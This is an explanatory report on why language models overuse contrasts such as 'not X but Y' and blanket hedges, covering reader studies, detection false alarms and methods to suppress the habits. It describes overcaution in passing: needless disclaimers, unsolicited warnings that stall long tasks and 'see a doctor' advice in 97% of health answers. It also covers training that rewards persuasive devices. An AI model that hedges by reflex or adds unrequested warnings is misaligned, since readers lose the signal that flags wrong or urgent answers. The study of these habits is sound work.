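*Why do LLMs so often say "It's not an X..."*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two guesses that fit the emphatic form better than this one. One commenter thinks that models have learned which devices persuade people and repeat them without the embarrassment a human writer would feel about trying too hard. Another suggests that chosen answers contain stylistic devices and rejected ones seldom do, so training rewards a device wherever it appears. The second commenter admits to only ten minutes' thought, but the guess matches the preference data, where raters in all four collections favour "not only X but Y". A preference for persuasive writing would not explain why models also decline the more impressive description of their own results.

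## What the habits do to readers

### How often "rather than" annoys

Zamaraeva and colleagues drew 1,000 uses of "rather than" from research papers, and two members of their team labelled each one as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled (unreadable). The readers saw the sentence and its neighbours but not the paper or the year. "Annoying" meant only that the use annoyed the reader, for any reason. The junior reader finished a PhD 5 years ago and the senior reader 17 years ago.

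| Source | Uses | Annoyed the junior reader | Annoyed the senior reader | Annoyed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 248 | 1.6% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 2026 papers | 652 | 11.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| 2026 papers with 35 or more uses | 100 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% |

Both readers found the 2026 uses more annoying, but they seldom agreed on which ones. In the main 2026 sample, 116 uses annoyed at least one reader and only 13 annoyed both. If their reactions had been unrelated, about six would have annoyed both. The labels are also somewhat noisy. Each reader unknowingly labelled 80 uses twice, and the second time the junior reader changed seven labels to or from "annoying" and the senior reader changed two.

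The study's biggest weakness is that both readers co-wrote it and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Hiding the source helps, though a sentence that mentions a recent model gives away its date. Both are also researchers in the field and highly proficient non-native speakers of English, so other readers may react differently.

Another reader, a second-year PhD student on the team, labelled 51 of the uses and found most of them annoying, including 12 of 16 from 2019 and 17 of 26 from a random 2026 sample. The study reports these labels in an appendix and leaves them out of its main results. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the newer uses are worse, so the evidence for a contrast between the years comes from two other people.

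### From single uses to whole papers

A reader who minds one use in ten will still meet an annoying one often if papers use the phrase often enough. Suppose each use annoys with probability *p*, independently of the others. A paper with *k* uses gets through without annoying the reader with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one use annoys is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The median 2026 paper contains six uses. At the junior reader's rate of 0.115 per use, such a paper has a 52% chance of containing at least one that annoys that reader, and a paper with 20 uses has a 91% chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to the count in every paper and averaged the results. They estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the junior reader and 42% contain one that would annoy the senior reader. For 2019 papers, the estimates are 1% and zero.

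The senior reader's 42% is probably too high, because the uses that annoyed this reader clustered in the same papers, which leaves fewer papers with any. In 24 pairs of these uses, both came from the same paper, when random labels would have produced about six such pairs. The senior reader's rate also rose from 5.6% in the first batch of labels to 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. For a paper with six uses, that increase raises the estimated chance that at least one annoys the reader from 29% to 47%.

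The labelling page also highlighted the phrase, so someone reading a paper for its content may pass over uses that would have annoyed them in the test.

### What the annoying uses have in common

Annoying uses tend to present the asserted alternative favourably and the rejected one unfavourably. GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each 2026 use presents its two alternatives, on the −2 to +2 scale described earlier. For the junior reader, the average gap between the two ratings was 2.21 points in annoying uses and 0.86 in legitimate ones. For the senior reader, it was 1.62 and 0.94. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also rated a sample of these uses, and its ratings showed a similar difference.

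Part of the gap comes from uses that present the rejected alternative favorably, such as an admission that a test is diagnostic "rather than a complete simulation of deployment". GPT-6 Sol put about a fifth of the legitimate uses in this group and few of the annoying ones. When the researchers left this group out, the gap shrank but remained for both readers.

Writers also disparage the rejected alternative more often than they did in 2019. It was rated negative in 42% of uses from 2019, 55% from 2026 and 73% from GPT-6 Sol's papers. Claude's papers were no harsher than the human-signed papers whose abstracts they started from, so a model can use the phrase often without disparaging the alternative more.

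Some rejected alternatives are straw men, positions that no competent author would hold. One paper in the sample says that something "reflects clarity rather than circular validation", which implies that another author might have chosen circular validation. Four people coded 2026 uses for straw men without seeing the annoyance labels. The two who had taken no part in the main annoyance labelling saw a straw man, on average, in 34% of the uses that annoyed the junior reader and 18% of those that reader found legitimate. For the senior reader the figures were 55% and 19%, but the 55% comes from only ten uses.

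However, straw men are hard to identify. Among the same 151 uses, one coder found seven straw men and another found 42. The annotation page may also have primed the two main readers, because its example of an annoying sentence contrasted "accurate, reliable results" with "inaccurate, unreliable ones".

Disavowals, in which writers decline a stronger version of their own claim, annoyed both readers more often than other uses. In a separate set of 398 uses, most of them from 2026 papers and GPT models' papers, disavowals annoyed the junior reader 52% of the time and the senior reader 21% of the time, compared with 9% and 5% for other uses. Text that a model has revised contains more disavowals. GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts contained almost nothing that annoyed either reader, but in its revised papers, a third of the uses annoyed the junior reader and a fifth annoyed the senior reader.

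The odds of annoying the junior reader were also 2.5 times as high for Claude's revisions as for its first drafts. Adjusting for disavowals reduces that factor to 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The senior reader hasn't labelled this set.

Other marks of AI style had no consistent effect. Uses near words such as "delve" or near another "rather than" were no more annoying than the rest. The junior reader felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but the share of uses they labeled "annoying" didn't rise steadily.

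### A sign of AI writing that also appears in human text

Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two PhD students on their team, a first-year and a second-year, to guess whether a person or a language model wrote each of 303 short passages. Two-thirds of the passages contained "rather than", and the rest came from the same papers but contained no such contrast. The table shows the share each student judged probably or certainly AI-written.

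| Passages from | First-year student, with "rather than" | First-year student, without | Second-year student, with "rather than" | Second-year student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 41% | 21% | 24% | 11% |
| 2026 papers | 48% | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| GPT models' papers | 37% | 22% | 43% | 22% |

The students suspected passages with the phrase about twice as often as those without it, whoever had written them. Yet neither student could reliably tell GPT passages from 2019 ones. Given one of each, the first-year student would find the GPT passage more suspicious 47% of the time and the second-year student 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger test might detect some ability in the second-year student. The 41% in the first row is the worrying figure, because all of those passages predate ChatGPT.

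Finding "rather than" in a text is some evidence that a model wrote it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often people now use the phrase. Suppose a reader thinks a text is equally likely to come from GPT-6 Sol or a person, then finds one "rather than". If people still used the phrase at the 2019 rate, the probability of GPT-6 Sol would rise to about 95%. At the rate in 2026 papers, it would rise only to about 68%. If the suspected model is Claude, the phrase is almost no evidence, since Claude and the 2026 papers use it equally often. Models probably wrote parts of those papers, so they are an imperfect guide to how people write unaided, but reviewers now have to judge papers like these.

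### The cost to human writers and the case for the construction

Professional writers have noticed that readers may suspect AI wrote their work. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the public media-literacy programme MediaWise, has always used em dashes. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, he says he now has to wonder each time whether someone will think AI wrote the piece. He also warns against quick tests for AI text, because most prove nothing. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis on writers who reportedly avoid wording that might look AI-generated, treats this avoidance as one way language models change the language.

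In his Cybernetic Forests essay, Eryk Salvaggio describes running part of the text through the writing tool Grammarly, which marked 27 phrases that an AI detector might notice. He also paid a detection company $20 to check a journal article he had written himself, because being wrongly flagged as AI could end his career.

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if people use it often enough. Salvaggio cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who points out that an accuracy of 99.8% applies to each paper separately. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and 50 papers over a degree, the formula used above for annoying phrases gives 1 − 0.998<sup>50</sup>, or about 10%, so about one honest student in ten would face an accusation at some point.

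More broadly, Salvaggio argues that the construction is a tool for thinking. It lets a writer state an assumption and replace it, as John F. Kennedy did with "ask not what your country can do for you". Salvaggio fears that if critics shame people for sounding like a machine, writers will give up structures they need for argument.

His defence is sound for single uses. Kennedy rejected an attitude that many citizens have, and a doctor who says "it's not your heart, it's a pulled muscle" addresses a real fear. Banning the form would remove these uses along with the empty ones. The two readers in the annoyance study would mostly agree with him, since each objected to only about a tenth of the 2026 uses and almost none of the older ones.

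But the usual complaint is about overuse, which Kennedy's example doesn't address. Mahadevan's example of jarring AI prose is "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution", which he dislikes because it is sweeping and has little content. A reader who has met that sentence pattern 50 times in a week can fairly complain, but the 51st writer gets the blame even if they used it only once and with good reason.

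### Whether "not X" leaves X in the reader's mind

*Slanguage* (Gonzales, 2026), an opinion article first published by The Conversation, claims a more serious harm, that "it's not X, it's Y" distorts how people process and remember information. It argues that the construction fixes people's attention on X before they reach Y. The article bases this on three experiments, none of which tested the construction.

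One is a 2003 study that Gonzales doesn't name but, from the description, seems to be Kaup and Zwaan's *Effects of Negation and Situational Presence on the Accessibility of Text Information*. Students read short stories with sentences like "Sam was relieved that Laura was not wearing her pink dress". Half a second after the sentence, the word "pink" appeared and they had to say whether it had been in the story. Other versions dropped the "not", replaced "was relieved" with "wished", or did both, so the pink dress could be present or absent whether or not the sentence contained "not".

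People took about 770 milliseconds to recognise a colour word that had followed "not" and 739 to recognise one that hadn't. If "not" fixed attention on the colour, they should have been faster after "not". In a second experiment with a delay of one and a half seconds, "not" made no reliable difference, but people were about 40 milliseconds slower if the scene contained no pink dress. The change between the two delays is uncertain, because it wasn't statistically significant when Kaup and Zwaan analysed both experiments together.

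Other research supports the weaker claim that X comes to mind. Shortly after reading "The bird is not in the air", people respond especially quickly to a picture of a bird in flight. Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006) argue that readers have to represent what a sentence denies to understand the denial. The effect fades fast. In studies that Giora (2007) reviews, "open" was no more active in people's minds than usual, or even less so, within about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds of "The door is not open". Tian, Breheny and Ferguson (2010), in *Why we simulate negated information*, found that readers of some negative sentences don't represent what is denied, and they attribute the difference to the context that a sentence implies.

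For long-term memory, Gonzales relies on *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004). A reader can remember "not guilty" as "innocent", but if a description has no ready opposite, the reader has to remember the original idea plus a "not", and may forget the "not". Gonzales reports that participants forgot the "not" in such descriptions more than a third of the time and remembered the reverse of what they had read.

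That is a risk for a bare denial, but corrective framing supplies the replacement in the same sentence, which the hard cases did not. In "This isn't marketing, it's a movement", the reader can store "movement". Gonzales's closing comparison omits that half and compares "I am a movement builder" with only "This isn't marketing". This experiment can't settle the open question of whether stating the replacement protects memory.

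Denying something can also weaken people's memory of it. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found in *If you negate, you may forget* that people remembered details less well after repeating them in negated form than after affirming them.

In Daniel Wegner's 1987 experiment, people told not to think about a white bear thought about it more than once a minute. They were trying to suppress a thought, which someone reading "this isn't marketing" has not been asked to do.

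There is better evidence that the "it's not X, it's Y" construction makes reading slightly harder. In many experiments, people take longer over negative sentences than over matching affirmative ones and make more mistakes. The extra effort is smaller when the context gives a reason for the denial. Unneeded corrections lack that reason by definition, so they should be the hardest to process, but this is an inference from experiments on isolated sentences and short stories.

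### Hedges, trust and reliance

A hedge can protect readers by making them less willing to accept a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

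Lowering readers' trust in an answer helps only when the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording of doubt to the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

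*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, described earlier, also found that people trusted incorrect turns less when only those turns were hedged. Chat models, however, hedge only some of their errors and also hedge some correct answers.

Suppose a model hedges all 100 of its answers, 90 of which are right, and readers accept 90% of plain answers and 70% of hedged ones.

| Hedges on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
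|---|---|---|
| No answers | 81 | 9 |
| All 100 answers | 63 | 7 |
| The ten wrong answers | 81 | 7 |

The blanket hedge keeps readers from accepting two wrong answers, but also 18 correct ones. A tenth of the answers they accept are still wrong, the same share as with no hedges. Hedging only the wrong answers prevents the same two errors, and readers lose no correct answers.

Readers may well stop reacting to a hedge they see every time, though the example assumes they don't. The hedge then fails to warn them on the one occasion when it matters. "See a doctor" appeared in 97% of the health answers that Reis and colleagues collected. Patients who always follow this advice make appointments they don't need, and patients who have learned to skip it may miss an urgent referral.

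## Attempts to remove the habits

A one-line instruction can halve the number of contrasts in a chatbot's answers, and software that checks the text as the model writes can remove a chosen wording completely. Removing only the unneeded contrasts and hedges is much harder.

### Instructions from users and developers

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT overuses the construction. In July 2026 Laurentia Romaniuk, an OpenAI product manager for model behaviour, told The Atlantic that ChatGPT's "contrastive phrasing" can feel formulaic. According to *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, OpenAI is working on ways to vary the chatbot's phrasing, and Romaniuk suggested that users meanwhile try custom instructions, which are standing requests that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Il Post reports that people who make social media content about AI share instructions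 meant to prevent this habit and others.

An instruction to avoid a habit becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes some continuations less likely. It does not change the model's parameters, so the habit returns in any conversation without the instruction.

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, found that a one-line instruction in Italian cut use of the construction by half to nearly three-quarters. GPT-6 Astra uses corrective framing about 12 times as often as people do in web articles, so if the instruction worked equally well on it, the model would still use the construction three to six times as often as they do.

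Instructions can also backfire. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of overused phrases, warns of a "pink elephant problem", in which naming banned words makes a model more likely to use them. Boggia's instruction evidently did more good than harm.

Developers can put similar instructions in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that GPT-6 Astra may repeat phrases across sessions and supplies wording to prevent this. One suggested prompt lists expressions to avoid, including "delve", "it's worth noting" and "This isn't about X. It's about Y." It also bans contrasts such as "X, not Y" if they introduce "an unprompted alternative that the user didn't ask about", and tells the model to avoid vague qualifiers.

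The rule about unprompted alternatives is close to the licensing check in Peng and colleagues' decision tree. It would let a model rule out the processor as the cause when the user has just replaced it. Read literally, though, it would also forbid a doctor from saying "it's not your heart, it's a pulled muscle" to a patient who hadn't mentioned that fear. It also sets no limit on how often a model can repeat a contrast once the user has raised the alternative.

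To reduce disclaimers, OpenAI suggests telling the model not to add unsolicited warnings "due to hypothetical risk". The line comes from a prompt that stops GPT-6 Astra from pausing for approval during long tasks, where needless warnings hold up the work. It would be a poor rule for health questions, because someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack and asks about heartburn remedies urgently needs a warning they didn't ask for.

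OpenAI publishes no before-and-after counts for these prompts and advises developers to evaluate them on their own tasks. Other instructions in a system prompt can reduce their effect. In the UltraFeedback experiment, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by about a third. A developer who asks for both honesty and fewer contrasts should therefore test the two requests together.

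OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to later models, describes GPT-6.2 Astra's writing as more concise and direct by default. Its suggested prompts address behaviours OpenAI has seen in these models, and none of them mentions contrasts. The habit may therefore have become less of a problem, but the guide doesn't include counts of contrasts. One prompt uses a contrast itself, telling the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, "and not as a continuation of intermediate commentary". This contrast is useful because the model has usually just written that commentary.

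Other marks of AI style have already declined. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the Graphite study described earlier, found that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known AI expressions 29% less often, but that it still uses corrective framing at a high rate.

### Blocking a wording as the model writes

The simplest way to ban a word is to stop the model from producing its first token. This also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. For example, if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also bans "cat". Banning the "it's not X, it's Y" construction this way could mean banning "not".

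The Antislop sampler, which Paech and colleagues developed, waits until the whole pattern has appeared:

1. The software keeps a record of each token the model writes and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. It searches the text for banned patterns. A pattern can be a word, a phrase or a regular expression, which is a search template such as "it's not [anything], it's".
3. When it finds a match, it goes back to the first token of the pattern and lowers that token's probability.
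4. It draws again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely compared with the best candidate.
5. If the same token comes up again, the software lets the pattern through.

A setting called ban strength, *s*, controls how far the probability falls:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

A ban strength of 0.2 divides a token's probability by 100. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is banned, the model might at some point give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. The ban lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, still about 20 times the probability of "mural". If the software keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top candidate's probability, "tapestry" stays. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of banned expressions from ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt called for them.

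Paech and colleagues also used regular expressions to ban the "not X, but Y" family in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The rate fell to zero, as expected when software removes every match. This result doesn't show whether the model made the same contrasts in wordings that the search missed.

A partial ban still lets the model write "tapestry" when it has no good alternative. The ban is much more likely to block a useful correction, because the model can nearly always make a plain assertion instead. In the example of the user whose new processor didn't help, suppose that after "The bottleneck", the model gives "isn't" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.05. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "isn't" to 0.009, so the software picks "is" about 85% of the time. The user then learns that the disk is the bottleneck but isn't told that the processor was fine.

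The model's stories scored slightly higher on a writing rubric with long lists of banned words and phrases than without them. GPT-5 scored the stories, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human raters.

The sampler is also slow, because the model has to rewrite text after every match. Output speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, and a short list aimed at contrasts should slow output less.

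Outsiders can't use it on every model, because it needs the probabilities of alternative tokens. OpenAI's guides tell developers to leave out the setting that returns these probabilities when using GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2.

### Training against the first token of a phrase

Paech and colleagues use the sampler's corrections as training data to avoid the loss of speed. Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), changes the model's parameters so that the model rarely starts a banned phrase.

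Each training example consists of the text before the phrase, the token that began the phrase, and several other likely tokens from the model's predictions. In one example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", a name that Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used about 85,000 times as often in its stories as people do in their writing. The chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

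Training adjusts the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each chosen token *c* and rejected token *r*, the method measures the gap between their logits, Δ = *y<sub>c</sub>* − *y<sub>r</sub>*, and applies a penalty of

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta}\right)$$

where *m* is the lead that the chosen token should have. With the default lead of 2, the penalty is 5.0 when the rejected token is 3 ahead and 1.3 when the chosen token is 1 ahead. Once a chosen token leads by 2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, it drops out of the calculation.

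Two further penalties limit side effects. One applies to the chosen and rejected tokens' logits only when they move more than a set distance from their original values, and it grows with the square of the excess. The other penalizes any change to the logits of all other tokens.

The table compares FTPO and DPO, both trained on the same data. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of short stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored stories of about 30,000 tokens.

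| Gemma 3 12B after | Banned patterns | Share removed | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns and did much less damage. These results depend heavily on its safeguards. Raising the lead at which training stops from 2 to 16 increased the share removed to 98% but cut writing quality from 68 to 20. Penalizing changes to the chosen and rejected logits more heavily raised quality to 70 but reduced the share removed to 56%.

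These figures come from lists of words and phrases. The method would probably have more trouble with corrective framing, because "isn't" can begin either a corrective framing or an ordinary denial, whereas "Elara" almost always begins the unwanted name. Training against the "isn't" token could therefore make the model worse at saying that something is false.

### An adapter with adjustable strength

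Boggia trained a model against the construction itself, using supervised fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original parameters stay frozen, and training produces a small set of numbers to add to them. For a parameter matrix *W*, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + \lambda BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller matrices and λ is a scaling coefficient. At λ = 0, the model is unchanged. At full strength, the adapter removed the construction almost entirely in Italian, and a lower coefficient brought it back to the human rate. A developer can therefore adjust the strength without training the model again.

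How often people use the construction depends on the genre. In a small English study of three Claude models, Boggia counted more than twice as many contrasts in the models' writing as in human speeches, but only about a sixth as many as in informal human answers to questions. A single coefficient can't correct both, because turning the habit down for speeches would leave even fewer contrasts in the informal answers.

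The counts also depend on software that makes many mistakes. In a check of the Italian version, 82% of its matches in model-written text were genuine, compared with 17% in human text, where most matches were ordinary uses of "but". The English version may not have the same error rates, but the table shows how much the Italian rates would change its counts. Rates are per 10,000 words, and the adjusted figures don't account for uses that the software missed.

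| Genre | Human, as counted | Claude, as counted | Human, adjusted | Claude, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With this adjustment, Claude uses the construction about eleven times as often as people do in speeches and at close to the human rate in informal answers. The same errors would affect the adapter. If Boggia set the coefficient with this software, a model that appears to match people would use the construction nearly five times as often as they do.

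The samples are also a weakness, because the human speeches and essays date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Boggia notes that neither of the two significant differences, in speeches and informal answers, would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres.

Matching the human rate also wouldn't ensure that a model keeps the right contrasts. Peng and colleagues object that suppressing a construction by frequency removes appropriate and inappropriate uses alike. In their Mandarin data, about 46% of model uses are substantive, compared with 64% of human uses. Cutting model uses at random to the human rate of 0.94 per 10,000 characters would leave the substantive share at about 46%.

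| Uses per 10,000 characters | Substantive | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Model after random cuts | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The totals match, but readers of the model's answers would get fewer useful corrections than readers of human text and more unneeded ones.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers could also stop rewarding the habit. The crudest method is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every contrast in an answer. If raters' choices give a contrast a reward advantage of 0.2, subtracting 0.2 cancels it. The penalty would also apply to contrasts that make a correction the reader needs, just as the caption penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* applies to both honest and needless hedges.

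Corrections for length are a precedent for removing these habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite such corrections in both the preference objective and the reward model, and the rescaled reward for Qwen3-8B shows that such a correction can work. But correcting one feature can change another. For example, the length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* raised a model's stated confidence.

A more precise correction would use preference pairs whose two answers differ only in whether they include the contrast. Peng and colleagues made such pairs to test reward models, and a developer could train on similar ones. The chosen answer would be the one without the contrast, unless the reader needs it. The training data should include both kinds of pair, because a reward model trained only on pairs where the contrast is rejected will learn to mark down every contrast.

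The labels would contain errors, since even trained annotators disagree about which contrasts are needed. Random errors would weaken the reward model's preference for the better version without reversing it. If one label in five were wrong, a reward model fitted to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the better version ln 4, or about 1.4 points, above the other. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If annotators tend to accept contrasts that sound profound, the reward model will learn to accept them too.

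If an LLM judge rates the answers, a developer could add the licensing check to the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could apply the decision tree but did not apply it when rating answers under a general rubric, so testing this change would take little work.

Hedges on factual claims need a different correction, because their value depends on whether the claim is right. A developer can ask the model for a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 and pay a reward of 1 − (*q* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

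$$1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.79 points for saying 70%, 0.75 for saying 50% and 0.70 for claiming to be certain. Neither bluffing nor excessive caution pays.

This method works for numerical confidence scores, but chat models mostly hedge in words. To reward "probably", the developer has to decide what percentage it stands for, and in 2026 tests, Liu and Cohan found that a model's confidence when it uses a given phrase varies by topic. Leng and colleagues tested their retrained reward model only on numerical scores. The method also requires questions with known answers, so developers can't use it to teach a model when a patient needs a referral.

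### When one form replaces another

Correcting one wording may lead a model to use another. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect this with corrective framing because several forms can serve the same purpose. If contrasts serve to make a model's answers look careful, "X, not Y" can still do that after "rather than" is banned.

Their own data may contain an example. The table shows uses per 1,000 words before and after the models revised the papers they had written from 2019 abstracts.

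| Model | "rather than" | "X, not Y" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 → 1.98 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 1.84 → 2.55 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 → 1.84 | 1.23 → 1.77 | 3.21 → 3.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 → 1.08 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.91 → 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.82 → 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.07 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 1.23 |

After revision, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" less and "X, not Y" more, and its total rose by 12%. Counting only "rather than" would have made revision seem to help. The same shift occurred in the papers it wrote from 2026 abstracts, where "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

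The evidence for replacement is weaker than these totals suggest. Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared individual sentences and found that when a model removed "rather than", it seldom put another contrast in the same place, so most of the added contrasts must be elsewhere in the text. The other four models increased both forms, which looks more like a general tendency to add contrasts during revision. Nobody had told any of the models to avoid "rather than", so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to that instruction.

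Human revision doesn't reliably remove "rather than" either. For 793 of the 2026 papers, the researchers compared the first online version with the latest. The phrase was slightly more common in the latest versions, though about as many papers used it less as used it more.

To test properly whether a model replaces one form with another, researchers would have to ban one form and count all the others from a long list. According to Druck, for example, Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers, and a search for "not" or "rather than" would miss them.

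### Deleting hedges without losing the warnings

Removing hedges has the same problem, with higher stakes. In Sadi and colleagues' test, deleting every hedge would make 72 correct answers clearer but remove the only warning from 128 wrong ones, raising the number of unhedged wrong answers from 390 to 518.

A filter that deleted every "see a doctor" and "go to the emergency department" would remove urgent advice along with routine referrals. In Reis and colleagues' tests, the urgent advice seldom went to low-urgency patients.

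Penalizing hedge words can also push a model towards vaguer claims, and a developer who counts only hedge words would record this as an improvement.

A more selective filter could use the consistency test from Yona and colleagues' study. The software would have the model answer the same question 20 more times and delete the hedge only if all the new answers agreed with the first. That would remove many of the unneeded hedges on well-known facts, but generating the extra answers would take more computation. The software would still delete hedges that the reader needed when the model is consistently wrong.
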